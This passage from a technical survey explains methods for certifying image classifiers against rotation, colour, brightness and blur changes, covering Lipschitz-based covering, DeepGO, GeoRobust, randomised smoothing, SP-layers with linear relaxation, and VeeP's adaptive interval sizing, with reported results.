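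Murray repairs the certifier by separately calculating how far rounding could move the scores anywhere in the permitted range, and requiring that much extra margin. In 32-bit arithmetic, the most precise version of the repair lowers the share of images that are both certified and correctly classified from 95.4% to 95.3% on MNIST, and from 36.0% to 27.5% on CIFAR-10. In 64-bit arithmetic, the repair does not lower this share on any of the networks he tested. The repaired certifier certifies no images for the altered networks.

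## Covering a range with test points and a bound on change

If the margin can only change at a limited rate, a test at one angle also settles the angles near it. The margin m has Lipschitz constant L on a range of angles if

|m(θ) − m(θ′)| ≤ L·|θ − θ′| for every θ and θ′ in the range.

If a test at θᵢ gives a positive margin m(θᵢ), the margin at a distance d from θᵢ is at least m(θᵢ) − L·d, which is positive when d is less than m(θᵢ)/L. For example, if L is 0.1 per degree and the margin at 10° is 0.8, the classifier is right at every angle between 2° and 18°. Finitely many tests verify the whole range if the intervals verified this way cover it.

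Given L, a program can keep testing the middle of the widest uncovered gap until no gap remains or a test fails. This method is sound and nearly always finishes. If the smallest margin in the range is a positive number μ, each test covers at least μ/L in each direction, so finitely many tests cover the range. If the margin is negative somewhere, the failing angles include a whole interval, which repeated halving eventually finds. The program may run forever only if the smallest margin is exactly zero.

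### Why a finite cover exists and why it is hard to recognise

A finite set of sufficient tests exists even when L is unknown. Suppose the margin is continuous and positive at every angle from 0° to 90° inclusive. By continuity, each angle has an open interval centred on it in which the margin stays positive, and together these intervals cover the range. A closed, bounded range of real numbers is compact, which means that any collection of open intervals covering it contains a finite number that also cover it. The centres of this finite set of intervals are the tests.

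The range must include its end points. On the angles from 0° up to but not including 90°, a margin of (90 − θ)/90 is always positive but approaches zero as θ approaches 90°. If the best proven bound on the margin's rate of change is 1/45 per degree, a test at θ covers only half the remaining distance to 90°, so no finite number of tests can cover the range.

Compactness guarantees that the intervals exist but does not give their widths, so the earlier argument against testing still holds. At 30°, the classifier with the narrow spike and the one that is always right both have a margin of 1, but the first fails 0.000035° further on. The margin at a test point therefore does not determine the radius within which the classifier stays correct.

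A proved Lipschitz constant L gives the radius each test covers. The spike's steepest slope is 100,000 per degree, so if L is 100,000, a test with a margin of 1 covers 0.00001° on each side. Neighbouring tests must be less than 0.00002° apart, which takes about 4.5 million tests from 0° to 90°, or seven and a half minutes at 10,000 images a second. A grid this fine is enough to detect the spike and to prove the other classifier robust. The million-angle grid covers only two ninths of the range, and the spike lies in the uncovered part.

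### The cost of more parameters

With k parameters, the neighbourhoods must cover a k-dimensional box instead of an interval. If one parameter needs N tests, k similar parameters need about N^k. At 100 values each, a rotation angle, two shifts and a scale factor require 100 million tests. These take under three hours at 10,000 images a second, but eight such parameters would take about 32,000 years at the same rate. If two parameters each needed the spacing that the spike requires, the tests would take about 64 years.

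Choosing the tests adaptively reduces these numbers when most margins are large, because a test point with a large margin covers a large neighbourhood. It does not remove the exponent in the worst case, where the margin is small nearly everywhere.

### Finite exploration with minimal steps

Other conditions can replace a Lipschitz constant. In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) explore a region around an image in finitely many steps. Each step, called a manipulation, raises or lowers some pixel values, or some values at an inner layer of the network, by a fixed amount. The search follows every allowed sequence of steps, called a ladder, until the sequence leaves the region. The points before and after a step are opposite corners of a box, and the boxes from all the ladders together must cover the region.

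The search checks the classification only at the points on the ladders. If the classification is the same at all of them, the region is proved safe, provided that the steps are minimal. A step is not minimal if it can be split at an intermediate point whose class differs from the class at both ends. Minimality has the same role as L in the covering argument, since both limit what can happen between tests. For example, the step from 30° to 30.00009° across the spike is not minimal, but testing its two ends cannot show this.

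Huang and colleagues acknowledge that computing minimal manipulations is not practical. When pixels have 256 levels, changing them one level at a time misses no values, but the search then has to enumerate every combination. Ten grey-scale pixels that can each take any level have about 10²⁴ combinations. Their tool, DLV, therefore starts with larger steps and refines them from layer to layer. Exact refinement made the steps so small that the search took too long, so they allow a limited error in the refinement. They also divide the values into groups, treat the groups as independent and search each one separately.

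These choices allow DLV to search large networks for errors, and anyone can confirm an error by running the classifier on the image. A search that finds no errors proves the continuous region safe only if the steps are minimal, which DLV does not establish. The automatically chosen steps change pixels or values inside the network directly, although the paper is motivated partly by changes in camera angle and weather.

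### DeepGO and the saw-tooth bound

*Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2018) uses a Lipschitz constant L directly. Its tool, DeepGO, searches for the smallest value of a function such as the margin. From each tested point, it draws two straight lines that slope down at rate L, one to the left and one to the right. The function cannot go below any of these lines, so the highest line at each point gives a saw-tooth lower bound on the function.

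Between neighbouring tests at a and b, the lowest point of the saw-tooth has the value

[m(a) + m(b)]/2 − L·(b − a)/2

and lies at the angle

(a + b)/2 + [m(a) − m(b)]/(2L).

DeepGO runs its next test at the lowest point of the whole curve. The table shows this procedure for an invented margin on the range from 0° to 30°, with L = 0.1 per degree.

| Angle tested | Margin found | Lower limit for the whole range |
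|---|---|---|
| 0° and 30° | 0.8 and 0.6 | −0.8 |
| 16° | 0.5 | −0.15 |
| 9.5° | 0.6 | −0.15 |
| 22.5° | 0.4 | 0.125 |

After five tests, the smallest margin is known to lie between 0.125 and 0.4. The lower limit is positive, so the classifier is right at every angle in the range. Further tests would narrow the interval.

For several parameters, DeepGO nests the searches. To evaluate one value of the first parameter, it searches the whole range of the second, and for each value it tries there, it searches the third. Each added parameter therefore multiplies the number of tests, although the errors of the nested searches only add up. Ruan and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete in the number of inputs that may change, while the number of neurons affects only the time each run takes. On a network with two inputs and 1,000 neurons, DeepGO took 1.8 seconds on a laptop, while SHERLOCK,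 a tool based on constraint solving, took nearly eight minutes on a more powerful machine.

DeepGO's image tests changed eight pixels of 14 by 14 MNIST digits, letting each pixel take any value from 0 to 1. One network classified a picture of a 0 correctly with 99.95% confidence, and DeepGO calculated that no change to the eight pixels could reduce this below 74.36%. The other classes combined could then have at most 25.64%, so the network's answer had to remain 0. Another network's confidence in the correct class for a picture of a 9 could fall to 1.8%, and it misclassified that changed image as an 8.

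### Proved and estimated constants

Such results are sound only if L is valid. The network's weights give a valid value. When a layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix and applies ReLUs, its output changes by at most the change in the input times the norm of the matrix, which measures how far the matrix can stretch a vector. Multiplying the norms of all the layers gives a limit for the network. To bound how fast the margin changes with an angle, the product must also include a limit on how fast the image changes as it rotates.

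The product is sound but often much too large, because the layers rarely all stretch the same direction by their maximum amount. The spike has just two layers of weights, with norms of about 86,600 and 4.9, yet their product is about 424,000 per degree, over four times the true constant. A grid based on that product would need about 19 million tests instead of 4.5 million. In deeper networks the excess can multiply from layer to layer. Computing the smallest valid constant exactly is NP-hard.

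Ruan and colleagues therefore also describe a practical way to estimate L, which is to multiply the steepest slope found so far between neighbouring tests by a factor greater than 1. They justify this on the grounds that the observed slopes approach the true maximum as the number of tests goes to infinity. But their proof that the saw-tooth lies below the function assumes that L is larger than the true maximum slope, which no finite number of observed slopes guarantees. On the spike, tests at 0° and 90° both give a margin of 1, so the estimated slope is zero and the lower limit is 1. DeepGO is sound when it uses a proved constant, but its lower limit can be wrong when the constant is estimated.

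### GeoRobust's search over rotation, shift and scale

*Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* presents GeoRobust, a tool that searches combinations of rotation, shift and scaling using only the network's scores. GeoRobust treats the allowed parameter values as a box and tests the centre. It then divides the box into thirds along its longest sides and tests the new centres. It can choose where to search next without knowing L, because each round gives priority to boxes that could contain the lowest margin for at least one possible value of L. If L is large, these tend to be large boxes, where the margin could fall further below its value at the centre. If L is small, they tend to be boxes whose centres already have low margins.

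If the margin has a Lipschitz constant L, the search gets as close as desired to the lowest margin, because it eventually divides every box. The paper proves that rotation, shift and scaling with bilinear interpolation change each pixel at a limited rate, and relies on other work for the same property of networks. Getting within ε of the lowest margin takes at most about (L/ε)^k rounds for k parameters, but calculating how many rounds are enough requires knowing L.

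To decide whether an image counts as verified, GeoRobust estimates a lower limit on the margin. It takes the lowest margin it has found and subtracts the steepest observed slope times half the sum of the side lengths of the box around that point. This estimate can be too high because the true slope may be steeper than any observed slope, or the true lowest margin may lie in a different box. On the spike, every centre has a margin of 1 even after five rounds of division into thirds, so the estimated lower limit is 1 and GeoRobust would count the classifier as verified.

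In the paper's experiments with one parameter, GeoRobust verified the same share of images as passed a grid search with 2,000 tests. For CIFAR-10 photographs rotated by up to 30°, for example, both figures were 66.4%. A grid can miss failures, although the paper treats it as the ground truth, so this agreement shows that GeoRobust searches well but doesn't prove that its verdicts are correct. GeoRobust used 244 tests per image on average, about as many as the 243 centres that five complete divisions of one range produce.

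The search saves much more time with four parameters. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the paper allowed rotations of up to 20°, scaling of up to 10% and shifts of up to 22.4 pixels in each direction. GeoRobust and a grid search both left 46% of the images without a failure, down from 74% classified correctly before any change. GeoRobust used about 1,300 tests and 4.5 seconds per image, while the grid search used 100,000 tests and 251 seconds. Random search with 8,000 tests left 49% without a failure, so it missed some failures that the other two found. These results make GeoRobust a strong attack on large networks, but the method does not prove enough to call the images without a failure verified.

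### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids the search for L by building a new classifier whose answers cannot change too quickly. It starts with any network, called the base classifier. To classify an image, the new classifier makes randomly changed copies, runs the base classifier on each and returns the class predicted most often. The standard form makes each copy by adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value.

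Let p_A be a lower limit on the probability that the base classifier gives a noisy copy the winning class, and p_B an upper limit on the probability of any other class. The smoothed classifier then gives the same answer for every image within an ℓ2 distance of

R = (σ/2)·[Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)].

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 1.28 and −1.28, so R is 0.64.

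The formula holds because moving an image by a distance d moves its whole cloud of noisy copies by d, and the old and new clouds overlap. In the worst case, the boundary between the classes is flat and perpendicular to the move. The probability of the winning class then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), while that of the runner-up rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + d/σ), and the two are equal at d = R. This holds whatever the network's weights and however steep the base classifier, because the noise limits how fast the vote can change.

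Smoothing would remove the spike's effect if the votes came from random angles. With a standard deviation of 1°, at most about eight votes in a million come from the failing range, so the smoothed classifier is right at every angle. The base classifier still fails at 30.000045°, and the certificate does not apply to it. Random tests can bound only the share of angles that fail, but that share determines the answer when a classifier decides by vote.

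Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so software estimates it from a sample. If the base classifier gives the same answer on all 10,000 noisy copies, then p_A is at least 0.9993 with 99.9% confidence, and with σ = 0.5 the certified radius is about 1.6. A larger radius would need more copies or stronger noise. Because p_A is estimated, the radius holds with high probability rather than certainty. It also applies to the vote over all possible noise, which a deployed program can only estimate by sampling.

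### Resolvable transformations

Pixel noise alone does not handle most semantic changes well, because they move images far in ℓ2 distance. *TSS* instead lets the copies vary along the semantic change itself where possible. This works for transformations that the paper calls resolvable. Applying such a transformation twice has the same effect as applying it once with another parameter value:

g(g(x, α), β) = g(x, γ),

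where γ depends on α and β but not on the image. Gaussian blur is an example if its parameter is the squared width. A blur of width 3 followed by one of width 4 equals a single blur of width 5, because 9 + 16 = 25. Adding 0.1 to the brightness and then 0.2 equals adding 0.3, provided that nothing clips the pixel values.

Suppose an attacker brightens an image by b and the smoothed classifier then adds random brightness to copies of it. The attack only shifts the random amounts by b, so the Gaussian formula applies directly to b instead of to pixel distance. With σ = 0.4, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, it certifies every brightness change of up to 0.51 in either direction. One set of random copies covers this whole continuous range, so no grid is needed.

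Brightness combined with contrast is also resolvable, but the parameters do not simply add up, so *TSS* derives a separate formula for it. The best distribution for the random parameter depends on the type of change. For blur, which can only be positive, drawing the squared width from an exponential distribution gave larger certificates than using a uniform distribution or a Gaussian folded to positive values.

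### Sampled angles and interpolation error

Rotation is not resolvable, because two interpolated rotations of 15° do not produce the same picture as one of 30°. The paper calls it differentially resolvable. This means that a resolvable transformation can turn the image at one angle into the image at any other, with a parameter that may depend on the image. The simplest choice is to add the pixel differences:

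image at 10.1° = image at 10° + (image at 10.1° − image at 10°).

Adding one set of differences and then another is the same as adding their sum, so this operation is resolvable. *TSS* therefore smooths with pixel noise and applies the covering argument to the rotated images. It certifies a radius around the image at each sampled angle and takes the smallest, R. It then proves that the interpolation error M, the largest distance from any rotated image in the range to its nearest sampled image, is less than R. If the smoothed classifier is also right at every sampled angle, it is right throughout the range.

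Shifting a 28 by 28 image with a black left half and a white right half to the right by up to one pixel, using bilinear interpolation, changes only the 28 pixels of column 15. With samples at shifts of 0, 0.5 and 1, every shift is within a quarter of a pixel of the nearest sample, so M = 0.25 × √28, or about 1.32. At σ = 0.5 with two classes, the vote must be at least 99.6% at each sample. With eleven evenly spaced samples, M falls to about 0.26, and a vote of just over 70% is enough.

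For rotation, calculating M exactly would again require checking infinitely many angles. *TSS* finds an upper limit in three steps:

1. It divides the range evenly with N angles, at which the smoothed classifier will vote.
2. Between each pair of neighbours it places n finer angles, including the pair itself. It rotates the image to each and measures the squared distance to the images at the two ends.
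3. It adds an allowance for angles between the finer ones, using a proved Lipschitz constant for the squared distance.

This constant depends on the image's brightness values, the contrast between neighbouring pixels and each pixel's distance from the centre, but not on the network. To avoid jumps when corners rotate into view, the method blackens everything outside the largest circle that fits in the image.

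The finer angles need no classifier runs, which saves most of the computation. In one CIFAR-10 setting, N was 556 and n was 200. Single-level sampling with the same precision would have required votes at about 110,000 angles, each using up to 10,000 noisy copies. The distance calculation took less than two seconds per image on average, and its result can be reused for any network. The program also stops drawing copies at an angle once the radius is known to exceed M, and abandons the image if any angle fails.

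### Results on ImageNet

*TSS* tested its method on 500 ImageNet images and trained a separate network for each kind of change. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly and for which the method proves that the label stays the same over the whole range, with an error probability of 0.1%.

| Change | Accuracy without the change | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy | Seconds per image |
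|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, up to 40% | 72.2% | 70.4% | 70.0% | 45 |
| Contrast and brightness, up to 40% each | 72.2% | 68.4% | 61.4% | 326 |
| Gaussian blur, squared width up to 36 | 59.2% | 52.6% | 51.6% | 46 |
| Scaling, up to 30% | 50.8% | 36.4% | 26.4% | 1,201 |
| Rotation, up to 30° | 46.2% | 37.8% | 30.4% | 2,358 |
| Rotation up to 30° and brightness up to 20% | 45.8% | 36.8% | 26.8% | 2,476 |

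An ordinarily trained network was right on 74.4% of the unchanged images. Attacks that changed the brightness reduced its accuracy to 18.4%, so smoothing helped greatly against them, and it lost little accuracy on unchanged images. Under rotation attacks, the ordinary network scored 37.0%, almost the same as the smoothed one. Under scaling attacks, it did better than the smoothed one, with 49.8% against 36.4%. For rotation and scaling, smoothing provides a proof but little or no extra resistance to the attacks, and it considerably lowers accuracy on unchanged images.

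The loss comes from the pixel noise. With σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier was right on 55.6% of unrotated images, but the method certified only 9.8% for rotation because the radii were small. At σ = 0.5, the figures were 46.2% and 30.4%. At σ = 1, both fell, to 32.2% and 20.0%.

On smaller images, smoothing reached a certified accuracy of 97.4% on MNIST for rotations up to 50° and 63.6% on CIFAR-10 for rotations up to 30°. Mohapatra and colleagues had reported only average certificates, but an average still gives an upper bound on the share of images certified to a given angle. Their MNIST average was 46.24°, so at most 46.24/50, or 92.48%, of the images could have certificates of 50° or more. The corresponding maximum for CIFAR-10 at 30° is 49.37%. By this comparison smoothing certified more images, although the two methods used different networks and smoothing allows a small probability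 of error.

### Later methods

GSmooth, which Hao and colleagues published in 2022, trains a network to imitate the transformation and combines that network with smoothing. According to *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks*, GSmooth certified fewer images than *TSS* in the settings where both had been tested. It certified 65.6% of images for CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10°, compared with 70.6% for TSS, and 95.7% for MNIST rotations of up to 50°, compared with 97.4%.

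GeoRobust analyzes ImageNet networks much faster than *TSS*, taking about 2.4 seconds for a single parameter compared with 20 minutes for scaling in *TSS*. It can also combine rotation, shifts and scaling. It is faster because it estimates the slope, whereas *TSS* proves a bound on the interpolation error. In the GeoRobust experiments, the rotation network from *TSS* reached only 20.8% accuracy on unrotated ImageNet images, instead of the reported 46.2%. The GeoRobust paper attributes this to a failure to load the network properly and limits the direct comparison to MNIST and CIFAR-10, so it did not check the earlier ImageNet certificates.

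## Checking whole intervals by adding the transformation to the network

A verifier can bound the margin over a whole interval of parameter values without relying on test points. Mohapatra and colleagues do this with a tool called Semantify-NN. They write the transformation as extra layers, place these in front of the classifier, and verify the combined network.

For a fixed image x, the transformed image g(x, ε) depends only on ε, so the combined network

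f_sem(ε) = f(g(x, ε))

has ε as its only input. An MNIST classifier normally takes 784 numbers, but the combined network for rotation takes one, the angle. The pixels of x become constants inside the new layers, which Mohapatra and colleagues call semantic perturbation layers, or SP-layers. A verifier built for ℓp balls can then check all ε up to size δ, just as it would check all pixel changes up to size δ. It only needs a way to enclose each new activation function between two straight lines. The function need not be smooth or even continuous.

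An SP-layer can give tighter bounds than giving each pixel its own range. Suppose the margin is x₁ − x₂ + 0.1, the two pixels start at 0.5 and 0.4, and the brightness changes by b, anywhere from −0.2 to 0.2. Both pixels change by the same amount, so the margin is always 0.2. A verifier given only the two ranges, 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.2 to 0.6, must allow for x₁ = 0.3 and x₂ = 0.6, which give a margin of −0.2. With an SP-layer, the verifier uses x₁ = 0.5 + b and x₂ = 0.4 + b, so b cancels and it finds the correct margin of 0.2.

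### Colour changes written with ReLUs

Semantify-NN describes each pixel's colour by its hue (position on the colour wheel), saturation (colourfulness) and lightness. Saturation has the simplest layer. Let l be the average of a pixel's largest and smallest channels. Each channel equals l plus a multiple of the saturation s, so the red channel is

R = l + d_R·s

where d_R does not change with saturation. A perturbation replaces s by s′ = s + ε, limited to the range 0 to 1. Two ReLUs apply this limit:

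ReLU(s′) − ReLU(s′ − 1)

When s′ is below 0, both terms are 0. When s′ is between 0 and 1, only the first term is active, and the result is s′. When s′ is above 1, the result is s′ − (s′ − 1) = 1.

For example, a reddish pixel with channels (0.8, 0.5, 0.4) has l = 0.6, s = 0.5 and multipliers 0.4, −0.2 and −0.4. Raising the saturation by 0.25 gives (0.9, 0.45, 0.3). Lowering it by 0.5 instead gives a grey with all three channels at 0.6.

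For hue, the wheel runs from 0 to 6, with red at 0, green at 2 and blue at 4. The red channel is m + d·φ_R(h′), where m is the pixel's smallest channel, d is the difference between its largest and smallest, and h′ is the new hue. The function φ_R is 1 from 0 to 1, falls to 0 at 2, stays there until 4, and rises back to 1 at 5. Each corner needs one ReLU, multiplied by the change in slope at that corner:

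φ_R(h′) = 1 − ReLU(h′ − 1) + ReLU(h′ − 2) + ReLU(h′ − 4) − ReLU(h′ − 5)

The reddish pixel has a hue of 0.25. A turn of 1.5 units, or 90 degrees, takes it to 1.75. There, φ_R = 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, so the red channel is 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.5. The pixel becomes (0.5, 0.8, 0.4), a yellowish green. Green and blue have similar formulas, although the 2019 version of the paper swaps their labels. If a turn goes past 6, further ReLUs at 7, 8 and so on continue the pattern.

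Changing the lightness to l′ also changes how far the channels can spread apart, because black and white have no colour. The spread is proportional to 1 − |2l′ − 1|, which is 0 at both ends and 1 in the middle. In ReLU form this is

ReLU(2l′) − 2·ReLU(2l′ − 1) + ReLU(2l′ − 2)

The formula gives the correct values of 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 0 at l′ = 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The 2019 version equates this expression with |2l′ − 1|, leaving out "1 −". That must be a misprint, since a factor of |2l′ − 1| would turn every colour grey at medium lightness.

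Brightness and contrast changes require no new techniques. In the formula (1 + a)·v + b, v is constant because the image is fixed, so the result is linear in a and b until it reaches 0 or 1.

### Bounding an interval with straight lines

Linear relaxation encloses each non-linear function between two linear ones. When the input of a ReLU ranges from a negative to a positive number, the ReLU lies below the straight line joining its end points over that range, and above any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1. The verifier replaces each ReLU with one of these lines, whichever makes the margin smaller, and obtains a linear lower bound on the margin.

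Take a combined network with this margin for a parameter z between 0 and 1:

m(z) = 1 − 4·ReLU(z − 0.2) + 6·ReLU(z − 0.4)

The margin falls from 1 to 0.2 at z = 0.4 and then rises, so the classifier is right throughout the range. The first ReLU lowers the margin, so the verifier uses the line above it, which is 0.8z on this range. The second raises the margin, so the verifier uses a line below it. The best choice has a slope of 8/15, and the lower limit is then

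1 − 3.2z + 3.2(z − 0.4) = −0.28

The verifier therefore cannot confirm that the classifier is robust, although it is. Splitting the range in half fixes this.

| Range of z | Lower limit from straight lines | True smallest margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | −0.28 | 0.2 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The lines fit more closely on a shorter range. On the upper half, both ReLUs are active throughout, so the margin is a straight line and the limit is exact. Both limits are positive and the two halves cover the range, which proves that the classifier is right for every z from 0 to 1.

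Splitting and enumeration both divide a problem into a finite number of cases, but each case in splitting is an interval with infinitely many parameter values rather than a single value. Two proofs were enough here, while tests at single values would have left gaps no matter how many were run.

### What SP-layers gained for colour

Mohapatra and colleagues compared four ways of certifying hue changes on a CIFAR-10 network with six layers of 2,048 neurons. The first two convert the hue change into pixel ranges and pass them to an ordinary ℓ∞ verifier. All figures are averages over the same 200 images.

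| Method | Hue change, in units | In degrees |
|---|---|---|
| The same range for every pixel | 0.00316 | 0.19° |
| A separate range for each pixel | 0.028 | 1.7° |
| SP-layers | 0.347 | 20.8° |
| SP-layers with splitting | 0.974 | 58.4° |
| Smallest failure found by grid search | 1.456 | 87.4° |

The SP-layers gave a certificate about 110 times as large as the simplest method's, with no change to the classifier. The separate pixel ranges enlarged the certificate much less, because they still let every pixel vary independently. Splitting then nearly tripled the certificate.

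The range between the certificate and the smallest failure found remains undecided, because the verifier's bounds may be too loose and the grid may have missed a failure. The grid spacing was about the size of the intervals used for splitting. An example command in *Semantify-NN* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2020), the code released with the paper, sets that size to 0.2 for hue. At that spacing, a failing range almost 12 degrees wide could fit between two tested hues.

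For other colour changes the undecided range was much smaller. On the same network, splitting gave average certificates of 0.314 for saturation and 0.244 for lightness, and the smallest failures were at 0.342 and 0.263. Without splitting, the certificates were 0.101 and 0.047. For a network trained on traffic signs, hue certificates averaged 2.310, with failures at 2.388.

### Why wide ranges have to be split

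More careful lines cannot always replace splitting. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that if linear relaxation certifies a set of images in one pass, it also certifies every mixture of them. A mixture is a weighted average taken pixel by pixel, like a double exposure, and the set of all mixtures is the convex hull. One pass here means one use of the algorithm with a single pair of lines for each activation function. The proof has three steps:

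1. The first layer computes weighted sums. Each neuron's value for a mixture therefore lies between its values for the original images, inside the range for which the verifier chose its lines.
2. The lines are valid for every value in that range, so they also hold for the mixture. The same reasoning applies at each later layer.
3. The verifier ends with a lower limit on the margin that is linear in the pixels. If this limit is 0.1 for one image and 0.3 for another, it is 0.2 for their average. A limit that is positive for the whole set is thus positive for every mixture.

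A mixture of images may belong to a different class from the images themselves. In an example from the paper, an ideal classifier classifies two images as a 3 but their average as an 8. One way to picture this is to overlay a 3, which is open on the left, with a copy rotated by 180 degrees, which is open on the right, so that both sides close. No single pass can certify both images as a 3, because it would also have to certify the 8 as a 3. This holds even with a perfect classifier or a better verifier of the same kind, so the two images must go into different passes.

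How much this matters depends on the transformation. Averaging an image brightened by 0.1 with the same image brightened by 0.3 gives the image brightened by 0.2, provided no pixel value reaches 0 or 1. These mixtures are already in the family, so certifying them adds no requirement. With hue changes, mixtures can fall outside the family. Shifting the hue from pure red to pure green passes through bright yellow, (1, 1, 0), but averaging red and green gives dark olive, (0.5, 0.5, 0). Similarly, mixing two rotated images usually gives a double image that no rotation produces.

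Some researchers choose a transformation that avoids the problem. *Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise* (2026) checks a system in which one network extracts features from an image, a noisy channel carries them, and another network reconstructs them. It describes blurring or sharpening by a single strength s from 0 to 1, with blur kernels that change linearly with s. The resulting images form a straight segment in pixel space, so mixing any two of them gives another image on the segment. However, s = 0.5 then gives an equal mixture of the original and the fully blurred image, which generally differs from a Gaussian blur of half the width.

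### Explicit and implicit splits for rotation

In what Mohapatra and colleagues call explicit splitting, each smaller interval gets its own pass, so computing time grows in proportion to the number of intervals. A few intervals were enough for colour changes, but rotation needed far more. The weight with which one original pixel contributes to one rotated pixel is 0 at most angles and rises as high as 1 over a narrow range. Even on an interval of 2 degrees, a straight line that stays above this peak is far above the weight on either side of it. With explicit splits alone, good results on MNIST and CIFAR-10 required about 40,000 intervals, which Mohapatra and colleagues considered infeasible.

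Their remedy is implicit splitting, which tightens the bounds inside a single pass:

1. Divide the interval into S smaller ones.
2. For each neuron, calculate the range of its input on every small interval.
3. Merge these into one range, using the lowest and highest values found.
4. Choose one pair of lines for the merged range, and continue to the next layer.

The merged range is usually much narrower than one computed directly for the whole interval. The verifier builds the matrices of the linear relaxation, which take a lot of computation, once instead of S times. But this is still one pass, so the convex-hull theorem applies. Implicit splits therefore cannot make a wide interval of rotations certifiable if some mixture of the rotated images belongs to another class.

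An experiment on ten MNIST digits shows how the two kinds of splitting work together. The table gives the average certified rotation in degrees.

| Width of each explicit interval | 1 implicit split | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3° | 0.27 | 50.0 | 50.12 | 50.24 |
| 0.5° | 0 | 40.0 | 50.0 | 50.2 |
| 1° | 0 | 30.2 | 40.0 | 50.2 |
| 2° | 0 | 0 | 30.0 | 40.0 |
| 3° | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30.0 |

With 20 implicit splits, explicit intervals of 1 degree certified as much as intervals of 0.5 degrees, with half as many passes. Intervals of 3 degrees still certified much less. Mohapatra and colleagues found that beyond some point more implicit splits brought no improvement, and they suggest the theorem as a possible reason.

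The main rotation results use explicit intervals of 0.5 degrees, each with 100 implicit splits, so a certificate of 46 degrees takes 92 passes. The middle columns below show how little the method certified without explicit splitting.

| Network | One pass | One pass, 10 implicit splits | Both kinds of splitting | Smallest failure found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two layers of 1,024 neurons | 0.627° | 2.515° | 46.24° | 51.42° |
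| The same, trained against ℓ∞ attacks | 1.376° | 2.866° | 45.49° | 46.02° |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.008° | 0.042° | 10.65° | 30.81° |

Training the MNIST network against small pixel changes made it easier to verify, narrowing the undecided range from about 5 degrees to half a degree. It did not make the network more robust to rotation, since the average angle at which a failure was found fell from 51.42 to 46.02 degrees. On the CIFAR-10 network, about 20 degrees remained undecided even with both kinds of splitting. Later methods compute tighter bounds on rotated pixels.

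### Learning how large each interval should be

Someone who splits a range still has to choose the interval sizes. Proofs fail when the intervals are too wide, and the verifier wastes time on easy cases if they are too narrow. A common approach, branch and bound, tries the whole range first and halves any part it fails to verify, so it spends much of its time on intervals that are too wide to verify.

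Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2022), in *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods*, describe VeeP, a program that predicts a good size for the next interval from the results of the previous ones. It moves outwards from the original image and estimates two quantities for an interval of width δ:

- The sensitivity is the verifier's lower limit on the margin. The proof succeeds if this is positive. VeeP models it as a + b·exp(c·δ).
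- The velocity is the width certified per unit of computing time. VeeP models it as k·δ·exp(−r·δ), because wide intervals can take disproportionately long to verify.

VeeP fits the constants to recent steps and chooses the width with the highest predicted velocity among those with a positive predicted sensitivity. For instance, with r = 50 the velocity is greatest at a width of 0.02, but if the predicted sensitivity drops to zero at 0.015, VeeP chooses a width just below 0.015. In one example that varied the brightness of an ImageNet photograph, VeeP began with fixed steps of 0.0001 and 0.001, then predicted 0.0028 for the third. All three proofs succeeded, and VeeP continued to its target of 0.2.

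A poor prediction slows verification but does not make it unsound, because a sound verifier, GPUPoly in the experiments, still has to prove each interval. If a proof fails, VeeP tries a narrower interval, and it stops when a step of 0.00001 fails. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen then assume that a misclassified image lies within that step. The failed proof does not establish this, because GPUPoly is incomplete and may fail even where the classifier is right.

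The target for each image was the smallest failure found by a grid search. The table shows how much of the distance to this target each method verified and its average time, over 50 images per row. The competing methods are branch and bound, and splitting into intervals of equal width.

| Dataset and change | VeeP | Branch and bound | Equal intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, hue | 99%, 28 min | 62%, 59 min | 77%, 49 min |
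| CIFAR-10, saturation | 98%, 6 min | 100%, 21 min | 96%, 69 min |
| CIFAR-10, brightness and contrast | 96%, 73 min | 49%, 145 min | 30%, 164 min |
| ImageNet, hue | 78%, 41 min | 25%, 67 min | 37%, 68 min |
| ImageNet, lightness | 93%, 65 min | 17%, 83 min | 52%, 71 min |

Across all such tasks, VeeP verified 96% of the distance in 29 minutes on average, compared with 74% in 54 minutes for branch and bound and 73% in 62 minutes for equal intervals. Without a time limit, VeeP was 4.4 times as fast as branch and bound and 10.2 times as fast as equal intervals. It was 1.2 times slower than an imaginary program that knows the best width for every step in advance. On two larger networks, with only ten images per task, VeeP verified 96% of the distance, compared with 44% for branch and bound.

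The networks' training may partly explain the high percentages, because all the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers were adversarially trained against pixel changes, which tends to make a network easier to verify. VeeP handles at most two parameters, since covering a rectangle of brightness and contrast values takes many more pieces than covering a line. For the combined change on CIFAR-10, each method had eight graphics processors for up to three hours, compared with one processor for up to 90 minutes on the CIFAR-10 hue task.

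SP-layers also had to change before they could work on larger images. If every pixel is connected to every channel of every other pixel, the colour layer for a 224 by 224 photograph has about 7.6 billion weights and takes more than 60 gigabytes. A pixel's new colour depends only on that pixel, so almost all these weights are zero, and Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen store only the nonzero ones.

### Transformations learned from examples

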